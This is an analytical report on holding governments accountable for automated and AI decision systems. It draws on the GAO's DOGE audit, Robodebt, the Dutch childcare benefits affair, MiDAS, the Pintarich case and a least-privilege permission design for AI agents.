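Four agencies reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, some of which held sensitive personal information. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) concludes that the extent and level of that access "could not be determined" from what the agencies supplied. The Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs did not respond to the requests.

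The agencies gave several reasons for withholding records from GAO, according to *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026). The consumer finance bureau, the securities regulator and the Department of Education cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. The consumer finance bureau also complained of an "undue burden". The top lawyer at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) argued that GAO had no authority to carry out an audit for a committee's ranking member, its most senior member from the minority party. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that NOAA was one of two agencies that disputed GAO's authority.

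GAO rejected these arguments, replying that it had routinely obtained the same kind of information in earlier cybersecurity audits and kept it confidential. That reply is persuasive on secrecy, because the auditors have to protect sensitive records just as the agency does. A lawsuit is a weak reason to keep records from Congress's own auditors, though it may be a good reason for an agency to be careful about what it publishes.

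An earlier audit at the Treasury shows what the six agencies' records might have contained. DOGE staff there had broad access to three federal payment systems in early 2025. The bureau that runs the systems had put in place only five of the 14 security controls GAO checked. GAO also found that one DOGE employee sent payment information to another agency's team without encrypting it or getting approval. By September 2026, the bureau had carried out none of GAO's six recommendations. Because records are missing at the six agencies, nobody outside them can rule out that something similar happened there, though the missing records don't prove that it did.

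The problem goes beyond these six. MeriTalk reported that GAO asked 25 agencies for records for another review of DOGE staff, and that ten did not provide them or sent them too late. OMB declined to meet with GAO for its 2025 review of AI requirements. The health department, however, says it has been responsive and has given GAO extensive information, according to the Daily Herald.

Earlier administrations were also slow to cooperate with auditors. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* describes how President Biden's Department of Education regularly delayed giving GAO information until members of Congress intervened. GAO eventually got what it needed and exposed serious errors, whereas the DOGE audit ended without the records. The Democrats who had requested the DOGE audit could complain but could not issue subpoenas on their own, because Republicans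 controlled the committees. The power of a legislature's audit office therefore depends on the majority's support.

### Who can dismiss the auditor

Inspectors general work inside the agency, close to the records, but the president can remove them. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Who watches the watchdogs?* that President Trump has fired nearly 20, and that in 2025 his administration put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates their work. The law requires a president to give Congress advance notice of a removal and the reasons for it, but Congress cannot veto the removal.

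Inspectors general have continued to publish critical audits since nearly 20 of their colleagues were dismissed. In September 2026 alone, they criticised the tax service's AI records and the Small Business Administration's AI governance. But the dismissals give them a good reason to choose safer topics, and published reports are a poor measure of their independence because nobody can count the investigations they avoided for fear of losing their jobs.

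Congress would now find it difficult to protect inspectors general by allowing their removal only for misconduct. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court overruled the precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, as Caputo explains. Similar protection for inspectors general might well fail too. Strengthening auditors who work for Congress would be safer. For instance, Congress could require agencies to send GAO a copy of certain logs automatically, so that an agency could not withhold them later.

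### Should courts trust an audited system?

Judges also review what agencies do, but few could tell a good model from a bad one. Caputo proposes an approach he calls "deference to audit", in which judges would ask whether the agency had properly audited its AI instead of trying to evaluate the model themselves.

An agency would have to keep a dossier on each important system, covering what the system decides, where its data came from, how well it performs for different groups, how testers tried to break it, who is responsible for it and every change made to it. The agency would also need independent verification that it had met the auditing standards. In return, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable. They would be more sceptical of an agency without such an audit.

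If the man whose rent claim the agency refused were to sue, the agency might produce a dossier showing that version 4.2 was right on 97 per cent of 5,000 test claims and that outside auditors had confirmed the result. The judge would start by presuming that the model was sound. The man could still win by identifying a specific flaw, and the dossier would help him find one. For example, he might discover that the test claims included nobody whose income had fallen since their last tax return.

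If an update to a model moved the share of refused claims past a threshold set in advance, the agency would have to revise the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect. Minor updates would need only an entry in the change log. This rule would catch some of the unannounced updates that pre-deployment reviews miss.

Critics could fairly object that this adds paperwork to a government that already has too much. Caputo concedes that the plan fails if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the models. The hope is that one audit can cover many decisions. If an agency handles a million claims a year, a single $500,000 audit adds only 50 cents to each. But if the supplier replaces the model every month and each version needs a full audit, the cost rises to $6 a claim, and the agency will be tempted to classify every change as minor to avoid the expense.

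A more serious problem is that the plan would give auditors more power without making them more independent. Caputo would combine audit units inside agencies with GAO, inspectors general and a central reviewer, possibly in OMB. The president controls OMB and can dismiss inspectors general, and agencies have recently refused GAO's requests. Favourable audits would become valuable in court, so agencies would have more reason to pressure the auditors. Caputo accepts that internal auditors may lack independence and that external auditors need more technical staff. Courts would still need a way to discount audits by people who could not safely have given the system a failing result.

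An audit also measures how a system performs across many cases, which does not establish whether it decided a particular claim correctly. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time still gets 30,000 of a million claims wrong. The presumption should therefore cover only the model's general reliability, not the facts of a person's case.

The proposal seems more useful for penalising agencies that lack adequate records than for protecting agencies that have them. A judge has good reason to distrust an agency that has no audit and no usable log. If the agency cannot establish which version of a model processed a claim, or what data the model used, a court could order it to decide the claim again without the model. It is less clear that a judge should trust an agency because it has extensive documentation, especially when the auditors are under pressure.

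## Accountability when an AI system causes harm

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, a court holds an agency to account when it makes the agency decide a claim again.

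The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An audit office can expose a failure and leave parliament to deal with the minister. But Bovens insists that consequences must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

Accountability differs from responsibility for a task, legal liability and transparency, though people often confuse them. The caseworker who refused a man's rent claim without opening his tax record was responsible for deciding it, but she is accountable only if someone can make her explain the refusal and can act on her answer. Legal liability is a duty to pay damages or accept a punishment. An agency may pay damages without explaining itself, and a minister may have to resign without breaking any law. Transparency lets outsiders see what happened. The American AI inventory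 provides some, but nobody has to read it or act on it.

Bovens also describes "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision in a large organisation that a forum struggles to work out who did what. The forum can hold accountable the whole organisation, the person at the top, every member, or each person for their own part. Bovens thinks the last option is morally the best, but it requires records of what each person knew and did.

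### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme popularly called Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. A royal commission investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

The department's software compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with what people had declared each fortnight while on benefits. If the figures differed, the person had to explain the difference online. If they didn't reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year, and calculated a debt from that average.

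Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The software would spread her earnings evenly across the year, at A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, it would calculate an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all. A 10 per cent penalty could raise that to A$2,860. She would owe nothing, because the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight.

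Staff had previously checked about 20,000 suspicious files a year by hand and asked employers for details. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three past years, and people had to prove they did not owe the money. Some could not get payslips because their employer had closed. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

Officials had many chances to stop the scheme. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging people's income might not be consistent with the law. Ministers read in February 2015 that the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal officials prepared for Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so officials could expect the software to average the income of most of the rest. By January 2017,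 newspapers were carrying many reports of false debts, and one reported a young man's suicide.

Oversight bodies also failed to stop the scheme. The national ombudsman investigated in 2017, received misleading explanations from officials, and reported that the scheme's rules reflected the law. Ministers then used that report against their critics. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because averaging did not prove that the money was owed. The department corrected those cases but continued the scheme. The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt could not use them. In August 2018, an outside law firm's draft advice also concluded that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had it finalised.

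The Federal Court forced a change after two people sued in 2019. That November, five years after the first legal warning, the government stopped relying on income averaging alone. The court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts. Estimates of how many people Robodebt affected range from 433,000 in *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the royal commission, to 450,000 in SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*.

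Few individuals faced consequences. The *Executive summary* from the APSC, which oversees Australia's public service, reports that 12 current and former officials breached the service's code of conduct 97 times. Only the four who still worked in the public service received sanctions, which ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions.

The royal commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in July 2023. *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025) recounts that the NACC decided in June 2024 not to investigate, essentially because doing so would not add value in the public interest. The NACC reversed that decision and opened an investigation in April 2025. In March 2026, it found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet proposal and that another had intentionally misled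 the ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development while he was a minister. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC blamed federal departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading.

Neither official will face prosecution. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that key admissions from the investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings, and that the remaining evidence was too weak. A forum that can compel people to explain themselves may therefore learn more but have less power to punish them.

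### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of mistakes, so that officials could check the riskiest. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) reports Amnesty International's conclusion that this gave people of other nationalities higher risk scores.

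The model influenced whom officials investigated, but a separate rule determined how much families lost. The authority often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small error, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) describes a mother who received a letter in 2012 demanding that she repay her benefits from 2008 onwards. The model was not yet in use, so the authority could ruin families without it, but the model made things worse by directing officials towards particular groups.

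The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). Sandra Palmen, then a lawyer at the authority, advised in March 2017 that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers set her memo aside. The national ombudsman criticised the authority that August.

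Parliament was the forum that finally brought down the government. It published a damning inquiry in December 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021, almost four years after Palmen's memo. Bovens calls this hierarchical accountability, in which the people at the top take the blame for everyone below. The consequences were mild, since Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office until 2024. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data, but this only moved money from one part of the state to another. Prosecutors declined to investigate the authority for crimes. Bovens notes that Dutch law, like most European law, does not allow criminal charges against state bodies.

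On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, according to the parliamentary questions *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). If other courts follow this ruling, many more children could claim damages.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Its software compared claimants' records with employers' to find discrepancies. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a worker's wages evenly over weeks when the person had not worked. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If no answer arrived within ten days, the software could find the claimant guilty of fraud without any staff member looking at the case. The penalty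 was up to four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

Claimants' lawyers complained about the pattern and sued in federal court in April 2015. The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone later that year. Its own review, completed in 2017, covered 62,784 findings. Of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, 85 per cent were wrong. Staff had played some part in the other 22,589, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. That error rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud. Human involvement may have reduced errors, but the agency had not assigned cases at random, so the difference may have other causes.

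The state reassigned the agency's director and refunded about $21 million. In July 2022, almost nine years after the system started, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled four to three that claimants could seek damages for violations of their due process rights. In October 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to about 3,000 people, a small fraction of those it had accused.

### What carries over to newer systems

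| | Robodebt | Dutch affair | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | Over 400,000 | Tens of thousands of parents, plus their children | About 40,000 |
| Early warning | Government lawyers, 2014 | Tax authority lawyer, 2017 | Claimants' lawyers, by 2015 |
| Forum that forced a change | Federal Court, 2019 | Parliament, 2020–21 | Federal and state courts, 2015–22 |
| Consequences for individuals | Four sanctions, two corruption findings, no prosecutions | Government resigned | Director reassigned |

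None of these systems used a modern language model. Robodebt's central calculation was a division that anyone could do on paper, MiDAS mostly followed fixed rules, and the Dutch model was a statistical scoring system. Similar failures could easily happen with newer software. In all three cases, the tool produced accusations faster than staff could check them, and people struggled to find out why they had been accused. Under Robodebt and MiDAS, the agencies also treated a person's failure to reply as evidence against them.

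Every averaged Robodebt debt contained the same flaw, so a single legal argument could defeat them all. A language model used for such decisions might instead misread one file in twenty, each in a different way. Claimants would then find it much harder to bring a class action, because they would have to show what went wrong in each case. Tribunal members would also see scattered mistakes rather than the kind of pattern that members saw in Robodebt cases.

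### Getting something back

When a system wrongly accuses someone, that person needs the agency to stop collecting money from them, correct the decision, refund what it took and pay for the damage. Refunds are easier because the agency knows how much it collected. Compensation for lost homes, illness or broken relationships takes far longer.

Australia first settled the Robodebt class action for A$112 million. The royal commission then revealed that officials had tried to mislead investigations, and the claimants' lawyers appealed. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, which about 125,000 people will share, an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says claimants could choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment, for which payments are expected to start in mid-2028.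 The government had hoped to save A$1.7 billion over five years with a budget package built around Robodebt, but SBS reported that the scheme has cost it more than A$2.4 billion.

Dutch parents face a similar choice. They can state their losses on a government website and may get an offer after a month, or they can tell their story to the foundation SGH, a route that takes about three times as long. Four out of five choose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). They may distrust a website run by the government that wronged them, or want someone to listen.

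SGH completes about 300 claims a month and would need to complete at least 675 to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. Over the 15 months left as of September 2026, that higher rate amounts to roughly 10,000 claims, which would take until mid-2029 at the current pace. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that Palmen, who now runs the compensation programme as a junior minister, told parliament a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

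Correcting such errors early would be much better. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain their use of automation in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review, and generally stop collecting disputed debts during a review. It also recommended that the tribunal publish important decisions. Governments should add a duty to reopen every case that relied on a method a tribunal has rejected. Under that rule, one successful appeal in 2017 could have helped hundreds of thousands of people.

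Australia has not fully learned the lesson. The commission asked the government to consider a consistent law on automated decisions and a body to audit them. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a private bill that would require transparency, human oversight and review rights. The following month, the government confirmed that it would resume severe automated welfare penalties suspended over IT errors and failures to follow policy. In *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026), advocates said the government had not shown how it had fixed the problems.

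### The responsibility gap

Investigators of Robodebt could find people who knew what was wrong. Some philosophers think that more autonomous machines will cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. They call this the responsibility gap, and the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it and had some control over what caused it.
2. With some machines, no person could foresee or control the harmful act.
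3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. Therefore, nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that machines cause.

*The Responsibility Gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that learning machines make it harder to assign blame for harm. If a programmer writes every rule, a harmful rule is the programmer's mistake. But a learning machine changes its own behaviour through experience, so its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning blame will sometimes fail.

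In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Blaming its programmers seems unfair, because they warned the army that the aircraft might choose wrongly. Blaming the commander also seems unfair, because the commander did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer. Sparrow argues that a just war requires someone to answer for each death, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

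Many military lawyers would argue that commanders already answer for soldiers who make their own choices. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under their control. This applies only if the commander knew about the crimes or, "owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known", and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

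This doctrine fits machines badly because it normally requires a subordinate to commit a crime, and a machine can't form criminal intent. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) points to a further problem in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Croat commander in the Bosnian war. In 2004, the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected a negligence standard and held that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". The Rome Statute's standard is broader, but proving that the commander knew a weapon could make mistakes would still not be enough. A machine may also act too quickly for a warning to reach the commander.

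A better reply to the claim that nobody has control focuses on the decision to deploy. Someone who lets a dog with a history of biting run loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but is clearly to blame when it bites one. Similarly, an official who deploys a system knowing that it is unpredictable understands and controls the decision that matters most, which makes the claim much less plausible.

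This reply doesn't remove the gap entirely. Suppose a commander must destroy a radar and chooses a drone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting civilians over a crewed aircraft with a 3 in 1,000 chance. If the drone then hits civilians, the commander still made the right choice and does not deserve blame. But the same is true of a careful surgeon whose patient dies. Some harms are nobody's fault, and that is no reason to choose the crewed aircraft. The reply does depend on records of who approved the system and what they knew about its errors, so the signature on an impact assessment matters.

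Strict liability makes someone pay for harm whether or not anyone was at fault. In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof proposes that states should be responsible for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even when no individual committed a crime. This would compensate victims without a long search for a guilty person. However, taxpayers would fund the compensation, and a general who never pays may not become more careful. States should probably accept strict liability and still investigate who approved the weapon.

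Too much blame may fall on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash, because the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where critics blamed the operators even though a misleading indicator light had helped convince them that an open valve was shut.

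A benefits agency could easily treat its caseworkers this way. If managers give a caseworker two minutes for each claim and a model that is usually right, the log will list her name beside every wrongful refusal but omit the managers who set the target. Investigators should therefore ask what each person could realistically have changed. In this example, the managers could have changed more than the caseworker, because they could have halved her caseload and she could only have opened one more record.

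### Accountability in the armed forces

When a strike kills civilians, the armed force that carried it out is usually the first to examine it. In the US system, officers assess whether a report of civilian harm is credible, and a commander can order a fuller investigation. Investigators interview those involved, examine records and recommend action, but other commanders decide what action to take. The inquiry into the Minab school strike follows this pattern.

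Two US air attacks in which AI was not a central factor show what can happen after a military kills civilians by mistake. In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 service members, brought no criminal charges, and offered families $6,000 for each death. In August 2021, a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished no one. Investigators attributed both attacks to mistakes by several people. Adding software to a targeting process adds another source of error and gives the people involved something else to blame.

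Victims have little power to force an explanation. American law generally does not let foreigners claim compensation for harm that US forces cause in combat, so any payments are discretionary. The Pentagon must report to Congress each year on civilian casualties, which gives legislators a chance to ask questions, but an annual total may not show whether AI contributed to a particular death.

### Telling legislatures about autonomous operations

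Malik and colleagues proposed in October 2026 that governments should have to tell a legislative committee about certain autonomous cyber operations within 72 hours of authorising them. The duty would apply to offensive systems that can act without a person approving each engagement and that could affect civilian infrastructure. The government would have to identify each operation's targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had reviewed who was responsible and whether the likely harm was proportionate.

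A written notice is easy to fill with empty phrases, so the committee could question the reviewers in a closed session. Reviewers who had never read the file would struggle to invent consistent answers. The committee would then publish a finding, with secret details removed. Purely defensive tools would be exempt.

The proposal borrows from existing American rules:

| Operation | Notice to Congress |
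|---|---|
| Covert action | To the intelligence committees, or at first to eight senior members in extraordinary circumstances |
| Sensitive military operation, such as a raid to kill or capture a named person | In writing within 48 hours |
| Offensive military cyber operations in general | Briefing every quarter |
| Proposed rule for autonomous cyber operations | Within 72 hours of authorisation |

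Malik and colleagues argue that one raid on a named person triggers a prompt notice, while a single briefing can cover three months of cyber operations. They overlook section 395 of Title 10, which already requires written notice within 48 hours of a "sensitive military cyber operation", a category that depends partly on the likely side effects and the risk of retaliation. The gap in American notice rules is therefore smaller than they suggest. Their proposal would still add something, because section 395 does not depend on whether a machine acted alone, and its deadline runs from the operation, whereas a notice at authorisation could arrive before the harm.

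Their comparison of oversight bodies in six democracies is more useful. They concluded that only the American intelligence committees could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for operations run as covert action. Britain's committee generally can't examine an operation until the prime minister agrees that it is over. Australian law excludes particular operations from review altogether, and French law excludes both current operations and the instructions behind them. Germany's committee oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units, and India's has no right to classified briefings. Governments often granted legislators access to secrets on the understanding that they would stay out of live operations.

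As a check, three copies of a language model coded the same laws separately and reached the same figure of one in six. This is weak confirmation, because copies of a model are likely to share mistakes, and these three agreed poorly on whether each body can compel evidence.

Malik and colleagues propose copying part of Canada's system. A Canadian minister can block a review of a current operation but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. Under their version, the committee would receive the record immediately but might have to wait to examine it. This seems a fair compromise, since the government could protect a live operation but could not later deny that anyone had authorised it.

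The historical cases offer less support. One is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and became public in 2010. Malik and colleagues, relying on journalists' accounts, write that no congressional committee heard about it beforehand. If it was an American covert action, the law already required officials to notify Congress, so they either broke the law or told a few leaders in secret. A new rule could fail in the same ways. The other two cases are Russian and Chinese, and Malik and colleagues accept that China has no comparable committee to notify.

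A government could also avoid the duty through careful wording. The original trigger depends on officials finding that a commander is responsible for the system, so they could avoid the duty by never making that finding. Malik and colleagues would fix this by attaching the duty to the authorisation itself. But a single authorisation might cover every operation against one country for a year, so one vague notice would cover hundreds of attacks. If each attack needed its own notice, 500 attacks in a quarter would produce more than five notices a day, too many for a small committee to examine. The law would have to limit how long an authorisation lasts and require a new notice when the targets or the software change substantially.

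The plan provides the forum, explanation, questions and judgement in Bovens's definition of accountability, but it leaves the consequences to politics. Congress can withhold money, and a hostile finding can end a career, but a committee whose majority supports the president might seek neither. The plan's scope is also narrow. A tool that ranks targets for air strikes would not trigger a notice, because it is not a cyber weapon and an officer approves each attack. Legislators who want to know about the uses of AI that are already killing people would need a broader rule, perhaps one that requires a notice with the tool's tested error rate whenever a force first uses such a tool in combat.

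## Delegating authority to an AI agent

An AI agent can easily have technical permission to act without the legal authority to do so. Lawyers and engineers both use "delegation" to mean passing on a power to act within limits. To find out who authorised an agent's act, a lawyer will look for a statute and a chain of officials, while an engineer will look for the account the agent used and its permissions.

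### How officials pass on legal power

A statute usually gives a power to the holder of a particular office, who may delegate it only as far as the law allows. Whoever receives it normally can't delegate it again without permission, because they were chosen for their own judgement. For example, section 113 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the defence secretary exercise powers through people or organisations in the department, though the secretary stays responsible. An AI agent is neither a person nor an organisation, so the section offers no obvious way to delegate a power to it.

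Ministers could hardly run a department if they had to sign a delegation for every routine decision. In *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the owners of a London food factory objected that an official, rather than the minister, had decided to requisition it during the war. England's Court of Appeal ruled that the official's decision was legally the minister's own. Under this Carltona principle, the minister answers to Parliament for what the official decides, and for choosing an official too junior for the work.

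The principle does not cover every power. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in the 1970s. A junior minister had signed the detention order, but the law required the secretary of state to consider it personally.

It is unclear how far Carltona applies to software. A minister could argue that an AI agent is just a tool that officials use, like a calculator. That argument works when the agent adds up a claimant's wages, but it is less convincing when the agent weighs evidence and chooses an outcome. The judges in Carltona had in mind officials whom a minister could instruct, question and discipline.

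Some legislatures have passed laws that recognise decisions made by computers as official decisions. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions that the minister would otherwise make, as long as one of the minister's officers is responsible for operating it. Section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 treats a computer program's decisions as the agency's own. Where no such law exists, a court may have to determine whether anyone made a decision.

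### The letter nobody decided to send

That happened in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014, he owed about A$1.157 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest.

The statute gave the Commissioner of Taxation the power to cancel interest, which the Commissioner had delegated to a Deputy Commissioner. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, could exercise it in the Deputy's name. After speaking to Pintarich, Celantano typed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter that he did not read before it went out. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed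 money from a bank and paid on time.

The tax office then told him that the letter was a mistake and he still owed the rest of the interest. Celantano testified that he had agreed only to a payment date and had not decided about the interest. He had wrongly believed he needed a senior officer's approval to cancel more than A$75,000.

All three appeal judges thought the letter, read naturally, meant that the payment would settle the whole debt, which would have saved Pintarich about A$318,000. He still lost by two votes to one, because Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest needs "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. The letter was the objective manifestation, but nobody had concluded that the interest should be cancelled. The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases would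 probably be rare.

Justice Kerr disagreed. He would have asked whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail that test, but a letter from the officer handling the case would pass. He warned that agencies could otherwise disown their letters by citing an official's private thoughts. He wrote that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when machines already make some decisions without human thought.

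In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had insufficient prospects of success, according to The Tax Institute (2018). The test set by the two majority judges therefore stood, though they conceded that it might not apply to every legal issue.

Kerr's approach suits automated government better. The majority relied on the case being unusual, but Huggins (2021), in *Addressing Disconnection*, describes a government-wide plan to use automation to reduce manual work. The more an agency automates, the more letters it will send that no official has thought about. *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, also argues for a flexible, modern reading of "decision".

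The majority's worry has some merit, however. If every letter bound the agency, a software fault could cancel millions in tax. Private law offers a compromise, because it can protect people who reasonably relied on a promise without treating every error as a decision. Pintarich tried to raise contract and estoppel (a rule that stops someone going back on a statement others have relied on) for the first time on appeal, but the court refused to hear those arguments.

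### Can an AI agent hold public authority?

Pintarich's letter came from a simple template. An AI agent could write the letter itself and choose the amount, so it matters even more whose act the letter is. The usual view is that an agent's official acts must belong to someone else:

1. Only those whom the law allows to hold a public power can hold one.
2. The law gives these powers to holders who can owe duties and answer for what they do.
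3. An AI agent can't owe a duty, and nobody can make it answer.
4. So an AI agent can't hold a public power.
5. An act under a public power is valid only if it counts as the act of someone who holds that power.
6. So any valid official act that an agent carries out must be someone else's act.

One objection is that legislatures can change the second and third premises by making an AI agent a legal person. They have done this for companies, which also have no minds but can sign contracts, owe duties and even run prisons for the government. Legislatures could do the same for agents, but the example of companies is a poor reason to do it, because a company has money to lose and directors whom a court can punish. An agent has neither unless someone supplies them, and whoever does so might as well hold the power instead.

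Another objection is that the conclusion attributes decisions to an official who did not make them. An agent could close 10,000 claims overnight without the official reading any of them. Ministers already answer for decisions they never saw, but under Carltona a human official has at least thought about each one. Treating the closures as the official's acts is reasonable only if she could set the agent's limits, see its work and stop it, because otherwise her only role is to take the blame.

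The argument is weakest at the word "valid", because it does not show that every act belongs to somebody. In Pintarich, the majority found that the supposed decision belonged to nobody. An agent could stop a woman's benefits without any official reaching a conclusion about her. If the law lets people appeal only against "decisions", the agency might argue that she has nothing to appeal, even though her money has stopped.

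In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company tells investors it is unclear whether an agent's actions can bind the user or the organisation that deploys it.

Legislatures could settle the matter for public bodies by passing a statute that treats an agent's output as the decision of a named office and lets people appeal against it in the usual way. The statute should also let the agency correct mistakes, but not at the expense of someone who had reasonably relied on them. Pintarich would probably have kept his A$318,000 under that rule.

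### Whose account does the agent use?

In computing, delegation starts with an account. Suppose a caseworker at a benefits agency can alter 400 of its 60,000 claim files, and she asks an AI agent to draft a letter to one claimant. Engineers could set up the agent's access in three ways.

The easiest way to give an agent access is through a shared service account, which many programs use with the same password or key. The account needs enough access for everything those programs might do, so it can probably alter all 60,000 files. The log will show that the service account changed a file, but not which agent did it or for whom. If someone steals the key, administrators have to cut off every program that uses it.

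The agent could instead work through the caseworker's login. This is a large improvement, because the agent can then access only what she can. But it can still alter 400 files when it only needs to read one, and the log will record its actions as hers. If it wrongly closes a claim, an investigator will assume that she did.

In the third arrangement, the agent has its own identity and a record of whom it is acting for. The caseworker signs in and picks the task, and the agent proves its identity with its own key. A central server checks what each may do, then issues a token, a short-lived digital pass that names both and lists the permitted actions. The file system checks the token at every request, and the token expires when the job is done. This arrangement takes more work to build, but it is the only one of the three in which someone reading the log can tell the caseworker's actions from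 the agent's.

### The overlap of three permissions

The token should allow only what the user, the agent and the task all allow:

effective permission = user ∩ agent ∩ task

The symbol ∩ means the overlap. This applies least privilege to a case in which one party acts for another.

| | Read files | Alter files | Draft letters | Send letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Her 400 | Her 400 | Yes | Yes |
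| Letter-writing agent | All 60,000 | None | Yes | No |
| This task | One | None | One | No |
| Overlap | One | None | One | No |

The agent can therefore read one file and save one draft. It can't alter any file, even though the caseworker can alter 400, and it can't read the other 59,999, even though the agency approved it for all of them. The choice of account makes an enormous difference to the damage that a mistake could do:

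| Arrangement | Name in the log | Files the agent could alter |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The service account | 60,000 |
| Borrowed identity | The caseworker | 400 |
| Own identity with the overlap rule | The agent, for the caseworker | 0 |

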